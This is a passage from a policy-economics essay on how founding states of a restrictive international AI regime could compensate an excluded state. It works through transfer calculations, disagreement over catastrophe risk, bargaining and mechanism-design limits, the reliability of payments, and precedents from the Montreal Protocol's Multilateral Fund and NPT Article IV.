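- Now suppose the regime passes the aggregate test, so the g's add up to a positive total G. If there are n states, set each state's t at G/n − g. These payments add up to zero, and every state ends up G/n better off than in the race.

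In the four-state example, G is 25.95, so each state could end up about 6.5 better off. If G were zero, payments could let every state break even, but no state could gain.

Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, prove the same result for software agents that trade resources. They also show that, until the agents reach the highest possible total, some further deal with payments would benefit all of them.

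This can be a reason not to exclude a state at all. If exempting the capable excluded state would raise the risk of catastrophe only from 5 to 7 percent, it loses 15.9 from closing its program, while the other three together gain only 3.6. They would rather exempt it than compensate it for closing. With these B values, closing the program raises the total only if an exemption would push the risk above 12.2 percent, as several exemptions together could.

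The proof assumes transferable utility, which means that a unit one party gives up is worth one unit to whoever receives it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) notes that this assumption makes different parties' utilities comparable, and that economists usually also assume nobody runs out of money.

The result therefore holds for total money, which may differ from total welfare. For instance, at a race risk of 10 percent, the regime without payments lowers total welfare but raises total money, so payments could still leave all four states better off.

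Closing the gap also requires that everyone whose gains count toward the total can pay, and future generations can't send money to the present. If their lives are worth 1,000 units, the regime passes the aggregate test whenever the race risk exceeds 5.7 percent, but the four states can't all gain unless the risk exceeds 8.7 percent. Between those figures, some living people have to lose unless governments can borrow against future generations' gains.

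When both assumptions hold, supporters of the two tests can accept the same regimes and disagree only about whether the winners must actually compensate the losers. The Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that the winners be able to compensate them.

### Disagreement about the risk

If the capable excluded state estimates the race risk at 8 percent while the others estimate it at 20 percent, its break-even transfer rises from 8.5 to 16.1. The others can still afford this because they base what they would pay on their own estimate. Even a government that saw no danger in either the race or the regime would need a transfer of only 18, the whole fall in B, so the founders could buy the cooperation of a state that thought the regime was pointless.

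Payments between states can't close the gap if every state doubts the danger. When all four states put the risk from a race at 8 percent, their total benefit is slightly lower under the regime than in the race.

Experts disagree by much more than this. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analyzes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. If the capable excluded state put the race risk at 70 percent and the regime risk at 5 percent, it would give up as many as 23 units to keep the regime.

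More research may not settle the matter soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophic outcomes and notes that dangers such as misaligned AI have no historical record to calibrate estimates against. AI models' estimates wouldn't settle it either. Kauk asked 241 models the survey question and got a median answer of 10 percent, but thinks the answers probably reflect training data, including published surveys.

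Forecasts that compare two futures are more useful for setting a payment than a single estimate of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and 2 percent if it progresses slowly. If a race meant rapid progress and a regime meant slow progress, the capable excluded state would need 13.1 and the others could pay 22.9. But the survey didn't ask about races or treaties. It also defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so valuing that outcome at zero probably exaggerates the benefit of avoiding it.

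States with different forecasts can't use the common solution of a payment that depends on who turns out to be right, because nobody can observe how a race would have ended if it never took place. If the states share an estimate but it is wrong, payments can satisfy all of them while the regime makes them worse off in total. This would happen if their estimate was 20 percent and the real figure was 8 percent.

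Each percentage point that the excluded state adds to its estimate of the race risk lowers its break-even transfer by about 0.63. The compensation needed may therefore fall if Roussel and colleagues are right that concern about AI is growing. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But this also gives the excluded state's government an incentive to sound more skeptical than it is, and the founders an incentive to sound more alarmed than they are.

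### Payments that shrink on the way

Corruption, administrative costs and conditions on how a state spends the money can all reduce what a payment is worth to the state that receives it. In the original example, the winners can pay 35.8 and the excluded state needs 8.5, so payments could lose about 76 percent of their value before the bargain failed. If only the leader paid, the limit would be 67 percent.

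The margin shrinks quickly if all four states think the race is less dangerous:

| Race risk | Winners can pay | Losers need | Share of each payment that could disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 35.8 | 8.5 | 76 percent |
| 15 percent | 26.9 | 11.7 | 57 percent |
| 10 percent | 17.9 | 14.8 | 17 percent |
| 8 percent | 14.7 | 16.5 | None, because the winners can't pay enough |

The worldwide halt, in which the leader also loses, could bear a loss of only 27 percent at a race risk of 20 percent.

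These losses put the two tests in conflict. If half of every payment is lost, the winners have to send 17.1 units to deliver 8.5. Supporters of the aggregate test then have a reason to oppose compensation, because it destroys 8.5 units, while supporters of the party-by-party test would still insist on it.

Doubt about whether the leader will pay can have a similar effect. Kapstein (2025) argues in *Side Payments in World Politics* that payments between states have to be credible to be effective. If the excluded state thinks it has only an even chance of being paid, the leader has to promise 17.1 for the offer to be worth 8.5 to that state, even if the leader fully intends to pay.

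The winners also have to pay for monitoring out of their gains. In Gan's game, each of two countries gains 1.5 from a mutual pause before paying for monitoring. Enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country 0.86 at the start, leaving 0.64 it could offer other states. That amount shrinks to nothing as monitoring gets more expensive.

### Losses of security and self-rule

Accountants can estimate how much money would make up for lost export income. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay's *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* describes how the United States settled a dispute with Brazil over cotton subsidies that had broken World Trade Organization rules. The United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year and kept the subsidies. An excluded state may also lose security, which is harder to replace with money.

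Suppose exclusion leaves the capable excluded state's income at 60 but gives it only a 70 percent chance of staying independent, and that it would value everything at zero if it lost its independence. Its B is then 42, as before. But a conqueror would take the compensation too, so the state needs 12.2 instead of 8.5. If its chance of staying independent fell below 53 percent, even the 35.8 that the other states could afford would not be enough. The others could instead protect the state, and raising its chance of independence to 84 percent would let it break even without any compensation.

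Some citizens might refuse to give up self-rule for any payment. There would then be no break-even transfer, and the founders would have to change the restriction. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would find it unacceptable to give up frontier research indefinitely. Adding an end date might persuade such a state even if a larger payment would not.

Most governments would probably accept some compensation for losing some control, but outsiders would struggle to check the amount they asked for. Gan acknowledges that the value of strategic control in the model is not based on evidence.

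### Why states overstate their losses

If the founders paid whatever loss the excluded state reported, it could claim a loss of 20 instead of 8.5 and receive 11.5 more than it needed. If winners contributed in proportion to their gains, the ally would have reason to understate its gain. Endriss and colleagues warn that their results hold only if this kind of maneuvering doesn't prevent beneficial deals.

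Compensation could often close the gap, but the winners may still offer too little. Kennard and colleagues model a state that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing how well the other side would do if talks failed. Suppose the winners think the transfer the excluded state needs to break even is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 25, and that the race continues if it refuses. An offer of 25 would always succeed and leave the winners with 10.8. An offer of 20.4 would leave them with 15.4 if accepted, but would fail 23 percent of the time. The lower offer leaves them with more on average (11.9), so they risk a refusal, even though in every case some payment would have benefited everyone.

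Kennard and colleagues also show that offering a state a choice of deals can reveal what it values. For example, one kind of government might need compensation of 16 to close its AI program, but only 4 if it could keep a small one. Another kind, which cares mainly about income, might need 8 to close its program and 3 to keep a small one. The winners could offer either 10 for full closure or 4 for keeping a small program. The first government would keep the small program, because 10 is less than the 16 it needs for closure. The second would choose closure, because that gives it 2 more than it needs, while keeping a small program gives it only 1 more. The winners learn which kind of government they face, but they overpay the second by 2.

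No design can solve the problem completely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation, generally no voluntary scheme completes every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The following example, scaled up from Manea and Maskin (2020), shows why.

Suppose the excluded state needs either 4 or 24 in compensation, and the leader would pay at most either 8 or 32. Each figure is equally likely, and each state knows only its own. A deal is worthwhile unless the excluded state needs 24 and the leader would pay only 8. Making every worthwhile deal would produce an average gain of 10 across the four possible cases.

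A leader that would pay 32 could pretend that its limit was 8. It would still get a deal half the time and gain at least 24 from each one, so the scheme must give it at least 12 on average to make honesty worthwhile. An excluded state that needs 4 could likewise pretend to need 24, so the scheme must give it at least 10. Each of these cases arises half the time, so keeping both sides honest takes an average of 6 plus 5, or 11. The deals produce an average of only 10, so somebody else would have to supply the missing unit.

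A fixed payment works even if the states are dishonest, because nothing either state says can change it. If an independent panel set the payment at 28, the excluded state would always accept, and the leader would accept if its limit was 32. This captures 9 of the 10 units, though it overpays a state that needs only 4. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The panel could base the payment on AI programs as they stood before negotiations began, so no state could raise its payment by expanding its program.

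Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) surveyed real bargains over environmental harm and found that most of the substantial examples involved more than two parties. It was unclear whether these bargains achieved the best possible outcome or merely an improvement, but the party-by-party test requires only that every party be better off.

### Dividing the surplus

A payment of 8.5 leaves the capable excluded state as well off as it would be in the race, while the others keep the whole surplus of 27.3. The excluded state's government could accept that it had lost nothing and still consider this division of the surplus unfair.

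If all four states shared the surplus equally, each would end up 6.8 ahead. The leader would pay 19.0 and the ally 1.1. The excluded state would receive 15.4 and the poor state 4.7.

The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. When value transfers one for one, it splits the gains equally, because numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

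The equal split and the Nash solution can differ when extra money matters less to richer states. Suppose each state values outcomes by the square root of B, as a cautious government might. The surplus above the states' new break-even points is 57.9, so an equal split gives each state 14.5. The Nash solution gives the leader 15.1, the excluded state 14.7, the ally 14.6 and the poor state 13.6. The poor state gets the least because even a small payment means a lot to it, so it is easier to satisfy. The Nash solution describes what evenly matched bargainers might agree on, which isn't always what seems fair.

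In this example, how states organize themselves matters more than the choice between these two rules. If the three winners negotiated as one party and split the surplus equally with the excluded state, the excluded state would receive 22.2 instead of 15.4. If the winners had enough bargaining power to keep nine-tenths of the surplus, the excluded state would receive 11.3. In the model by Kennard and colleagues, when both sides know each other's values and can pay freely, power affects the size of the payment but not the policy they choose.

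One could also argue that compensation should stop at break-even. *Social choice with transfers* (2025), which studies how members of a group should compensate each other after choosing one option for everybody, considers a principle that nobody should end up with more than their favorite option would have given them. The capable excluded state's favorite is the race, so on this principle it could claim 8.5 but no share of the surplus. It has a stronger argument for a share if the regime needs its cooperation, because it then helps create the others' gains.

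All these divisions assume that the race continues if talks fail. If the founders can impose the regime anyway and gain nothing from the excluded state's signature, bargaining theory predicts they will pay it nothing.

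## What compensation can be paid in, and whether it arrives

The capable excluded state in the four-state example needs 8.5 units to break even. Real governments would have to provide that compensation as money, access to AI models, a promise of military protection or something else. The excluded state would want to know whether the compensation replaces what it gave up and whether it will continue once the program has closed.

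### Matching payments to losses

Researchers usually call such payments AI benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term for efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. Governments and companies could share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), from Oxford, adds a safety condition by combining redistribution and technology transfer with efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

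Both works are mainly about poorer countries, many of which have no frontier program to lose. Compensation for exclusion has a narrower purpose, which is to replace something specific:

| Payment | Loss it could replace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a share of AI profits | Income, jobs and tax revenue | Can't buy frontier models that nobody will sell |
| Access to AI models | Cheap, up-to-date AI services | The supplier can cut it off |
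| Computing power | The capacity to run and adapt models at home | Chips age, and developers could use them for banned training |
| Technology and training | Skills and a domestic AI industry | The most valuable skills are close to the banned ones |
| Security guarantee | Military strength | Depends on what the guarantor decides later |
| Vote in the regime | Self-rule | The other members can outvote the state |
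| End date | The option to build frontier AI later | The state may no longer be able to build it |

Money is the most flexible payment, since a government can spend it on anything. Dennis and colleagues describe one version, the AI Growth Bond, in which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and distribute the dividends internationally. These payments would rise and fall with the value of the industry that an excluded state gave up.

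Access to models is worth most to countries that can't afford it. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. South Korea can pay the normal price and has more reason to fear losing access. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7 governments, recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses because a few providers can restrict or withdraw access.

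Offers of technology and training also tend to suit poor states better than states like South Korea, which already has the engineers and the electricity to use AI. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes a global hub for AI training and technical assistance, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggests patent pools and freely available models in more languages. A country with few engineers and unreliable electricity needs several of these at once. About a third of the world's people still lack reliable internet access, as Dennis and colleagues point out, so free use of a model would do little for many of them.

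A security guarantee could replace the military strength that frontier AI would have provided. South Korea made a similar exchange with nuclear weapons. It began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. Under American pressure it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and it has relied on American nuclear protection since. The episode suggests that a guarantee can substitute for a weapon, but that a state may start building again if it doubts the guarantor.

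A vote on decisions that matter could restore some of the self-rule that exclusion takes away. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other countries, lists several "seats at the table", from places in ethics working groups to a say in whether developers release a model. Only the last would give South Korea much control. Most countries now have little say in AI governance. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN review of seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none.

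### The payment closest to the loss

A state that could have built frontier AI, but is excluded under the regime, has lost that ability. The closest replacement would be to give the ability back, but the regime exists to withhold it.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much as it was, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. The essay argues that the United States may have to share power to get another country to give up an advanced AI program. China, for example, might fear that after it stopped, the United States would break the agreement and keep a powerful technology to itself.

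The leader could also offer something between money and full capability: models one to three generations old, models for narrow purposes such as medicine, or the best models under close monitoring. These are safer to share than the ability to build frontier AI, but they don't fully replace it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which the developers of a jointly run frontier project transfer the model to a licensed organization in each participating state. That organization would sell access to local users, while inspectors made sure that nobody copied the model or retrained it for dangerous purposes. South Korea, for example, could then run a frontier model on its own soil but could not build the next one.

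Sharing the model might leave the other states better off than paying cash would. Suppose a licensed copy restores 6 of the 18 units of B that the capable excluded state lost, but raises the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 6 percent because thieves have one more place to steal the model from. The excluded state's expected value rises by 5.2. The other three states together lose 1.8 from the added risk, whereas giving the excluded state the same benefit in cash would cost them 5.2. Sharing remains better for them as long as it adds less than 2.5 percentage points of risk, and the founders should pay in money if it adds more.

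### Why the payments might stop

An excluded state usually has to act first. It closes its AI companies, the engineers find other jobs or move abroad, and the chips go out of date. Restarting the program becomes harder every year, so the leader has less to fear from a restart and less reason to keep compensating the state.

Suppose the leader promises the 8.5 units in ten yearly payments of 0.85. In the first year, the excluded state would have a 50 percent chance of reviving the race if it tried, and this chance halves every year. The leader would lose 24.5 units if the race resumed, so its expected loss from an attempted restart is 12.3 in the first year but only 0.77 in the fifth, which is less than the payment due. A purely self-interested leader would therefore stop after four payments. The excluded state would have received 3.4 of the 8.5 units and would be 4.9 worse off than in the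 race. If its government foresaw this, it would refuse to close the program.

Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise to share benefits could leave a country that had planned around them more vulnerable than if nobody had offered them. The leader could also use the country's dependence on those benefits to demand new concessions.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two states racing toward transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives the first to reach it a lasting advantage. They argue that the laggard won't stop racing in return for continuing payments, because it knows the leader will end them once the laggard is too far behind to catch up. A single payment in advance also fails, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

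Sharing technology can work as compensation when money does not. In the model, the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research. The gap between them stays constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race if the sharing stops. The laggard also gets useful technology without paying for research, and both states face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

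Whether the deal works depends on how far the laggard is behind. In one numerical example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three ahead would rather keep everything. A leader that greatly feared accidents might share with a more distant laggard, but otherwise a country well behind the frontier could be too weak to get a deal. The deal also requires the laggard to remain able to race, an ability the founders of a restrictive regime would probably want to remove.

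*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies a more general version of the problem. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and a state with more territory is more likely to win a war. The weaker state accepts each small demand because fighting would leave it worse off than conceding. If extra territory improves the odds of victory enough, a long series of concessions can eliminate the weaker state almost completely, without a war. War can break out when a single concession would shift power abruptly, such as one that gives one side control of land beyond a river. Closing an AI program in small steps could therefore reduce the risk of a violent breakdown, but the excluded state might still end up with very little.

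AI could make promises even less reliable than they are in ordinary diplomacy. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. Another is that governments change, and so do the intentions of people who gain great power. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. But Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes easier if other countries doubt that the United States will ever become so dominant. The same is probably true of compensation. A leading country that expects to need South Korea's chips and diplomatic support in twenty years has a reason to keep compensating it.

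### Ways to make payment reliable

Payment in advance protects the excluded state, but the payer risks that the state will keep its program anyway. Instead, the payer could pay in stages, after each verified step toward closing the program. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests starting with reversible steps, such as halting a program without dismantling it. This preserves the excluded state's leverage for longer but also makes a secret restart easier.

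The leader could also deposit assets with a third party, which would release them to the excluded state if the payments stopped. In the example, the leader would otherwise stop paying with 5.1 units outstanding, so a deposit larger than that would remove the incentive to stop. The deposit should probably consist of shares in AI companies, because rapid growth could make a fixed sum in dollars insignificant.

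An excluded state could ask for assets it can hold on its own territory, such as chips or a licensed copy of a frontier model. Foreign suppliers can switch off an online service in minutes, but removing chips from a Korean data center would be much harder. This protection disappears if the supplier can disable the chips remotely, a control the founders might want for safety. Chips and models also lose value as they age, and five-year-old ones would be a poor substitute for current ones.

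Automatic funding does not need a new political decision each year. A treaty could assign a fixed share of AI companies' revenue to a fund, or set compulsory contributions for each leading state. Voluntary promises have a poor record. The UN asks rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded this in 2023. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a nonprofit, then moved to abandon the cap when it needed to attract more investment. A legislature can also repeal an automatic payment, but it must do so openly.

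A right to withdraw gives the excluded state leverage only while it can still rebuild its AI capacity. Finke recommends letting states leave an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center. After twenty years of exclusion, South Korea could still give four months' notice, but it might have neither the chips nor the researchers to use a new data center. A stronger safeguard would suspend its obligations as soon as compensation stopped, while it could still restart AI development.

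### Deciding when the limits end

If the exclusion has an end date, the excluded state loses less and needs less compensation. Suppose the 18 units that the capable excluded state loses are spread evenly over 30 years. A five-year exclusion then costs it 3 units, and it gains from the regime without any payment if the risk of catastrophe falls from 20 percent to below 15.8 percent. If the state needs another ten years to rebuild its program, it loses 9 units, and the risk has to fall below 5.9 percent. A short agreement may also only postpone the danger, in which case the risk would fall only slightly.

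The earlier treaties that Finke surveys, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, offer little guidance on when to stop. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave, and none specifies what would have to be true for the treaty to end completely. For AI, Finke considers several conditions for raising a limit on training:

- A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but AI may still be dangerous when it arrives.
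- A council of experts could judge whether safety research has made enough progress. Governments might disagree with its judgment or resent having to accept it.
- Members could wait for a period without serious AI accidents. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents deliberately, and a good record with restricted AI wouldn't prove that stronger AI was safe.
- Members could wait until they had created a single global AI project. If the project required a particular state's participation, that state could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

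These opportunities for manipulation matter a great deal to excluded states. In the four-state example, the leader's B is 110 under the regime and 100 in a race that ends safely, so the leader has a reason to call AI dangerous even after it has become safe. Finke warns that some actors may spend heavily to keep an agreement in place.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The limits expire unless the members act, so a leader that wants to keep South Korea out needs South Korea's consent. But Finke also mentions a variant in which only some members have to agree, and South Korea would lose this protection if it were not among them.

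The founders may also have to tighten the limits in the meantime. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that most proposals regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and note that this threshold would need regular revision as algorithms improve. If a regime banned training above a threshold and then lowered it, a state compensated for closing its largest projects might have to close smaller ones too. Its compensation should therefore increase when the limits tighten.

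### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol made countries phase out CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and sprays, because they destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance.

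An incremental cost is the extra expense a country faces because of the treaty, minus any savings. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $3 million and the new equipment saves $1 million, the fund pays $2 million. The fund does not pay for capacity installed after July 1995, to discourage companies from building factories in order to be paid for converting them.

China and India had not joined when the members designed the fund. The members budgeted $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined. Both countries joined by 1992. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close its CFC production, and each year's payment depended on verified cuts. India accepted a similar deal for $82 million.

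Industrialized countries replenish the fund every three years, in shares based on their UN dues. They agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and the fund has approved more than $4 billion of spending since it began. By 2010 developing countries had ended almost all production and use of CFCs. Monitoring was still needed despite the payments, because there was some cheating. Scientists found in 2018 that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery.

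Several features of the fund would help an excluded state. Developing and industrialized countries have seven seats each on its executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups. A developing country can also notify the other members that it can't comply because it hasn't received enough money or technology. They then can't begin noncompliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case, which comes close to suspending its obligations when the payments stop.

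But the incremental-cost rule would serve South Korea badly. Companies that stopped using CFCs could switch to other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, so the fund mainly had to pay for the change. A company that stopped developing frontier AI would have no equivalent product to switch to. The rule would cover the cost of retraining staff and canceling contracts, minus the billions saved by not training models. South Korea could therefore receive nothing, even if it had lost a major industry and some of its security.

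The sums are also small by the standards of AI. The fund's three-year budget for more than 140 countries is about what Dennis and colleagues expected the computing power for one frontier training run to cost by 2027. Rich countries could keep paying these amounts without much opposition at home. They also had a lasting reason to pay, because a developing country that had closed its CFC factories could reopen them fairly easily. An excluded state without chips would have much less leverage to keep the payments coming.

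### Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to a restrictive AI regime, since it bars most members from a technology that a few may keep. In return, Article IV recognizes members' "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article doesn't specify how much help any country should receive or who should pay for it.

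Part of this help comes through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects members' nuclear facilities. Its technical cooperation program supports work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and nuclear safety. The program relies mainly on voluntary contributions from members, with an annual target of around €90 million in the early 2020s. The agency pays for inspections mostly out of its regular budget, which members must fund. The help that rewards states for keeping their promise is therefore less securely funded than the inspections that check whether they keep it. Developing countries have asked for decades for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable."

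Help often went to countries for reasons unrelated to what they had given up. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. The IAEA has also assisted Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India, which never joined either, from their restrictions on civilian trade. The leader could likewise give South Korea worse terms than it gave a more useful country that had refused to sign.

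The technology most useful to the recipients could sometimes also be used for weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then began to restrict sales of the equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, despite the promise in Article IV. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), found that countries that received more IAEA help with producing and processing nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue weapons. The help may not have caused the programs, since countries that already wanted weapons may have asked for more help. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate over whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

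Still, Stafford and Trager note that only nine of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so. They think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine not to build them, though protection by nuclear-armed allies also played a part.

The IAEA makes the supply of nuclear fuel more reliable without sharing the means of producing it. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member state could buy if political disputes cut off its normal supply. An AI regime could keep a reserve of computing power in a neutral country for similar emergencies. Its operators would have to keep replacing the chips and models, though, whereas uranium can be stored for decades.

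The treaty also required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave the non-nuclear states a chance to demand better terms. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in exchange for commitments on disarmament and regular reviews that they could not enforce. An excluded state could make the same mistake with AI by giving up its right to refuse an extension in return for promises it cannot enforce.

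Peaceful and dangerous uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. A country can generate electricity from imported fuel without being able to make a bomb, so it can give up weapons and keep most of the economic benefit. A single frontier AI model might design medicines, run factories and plan cyberattacks. A regime that shared only safer models could therefore withhold much of AI's economic value, and an excluded state would need more compensation than the non-nuclear states were promised.
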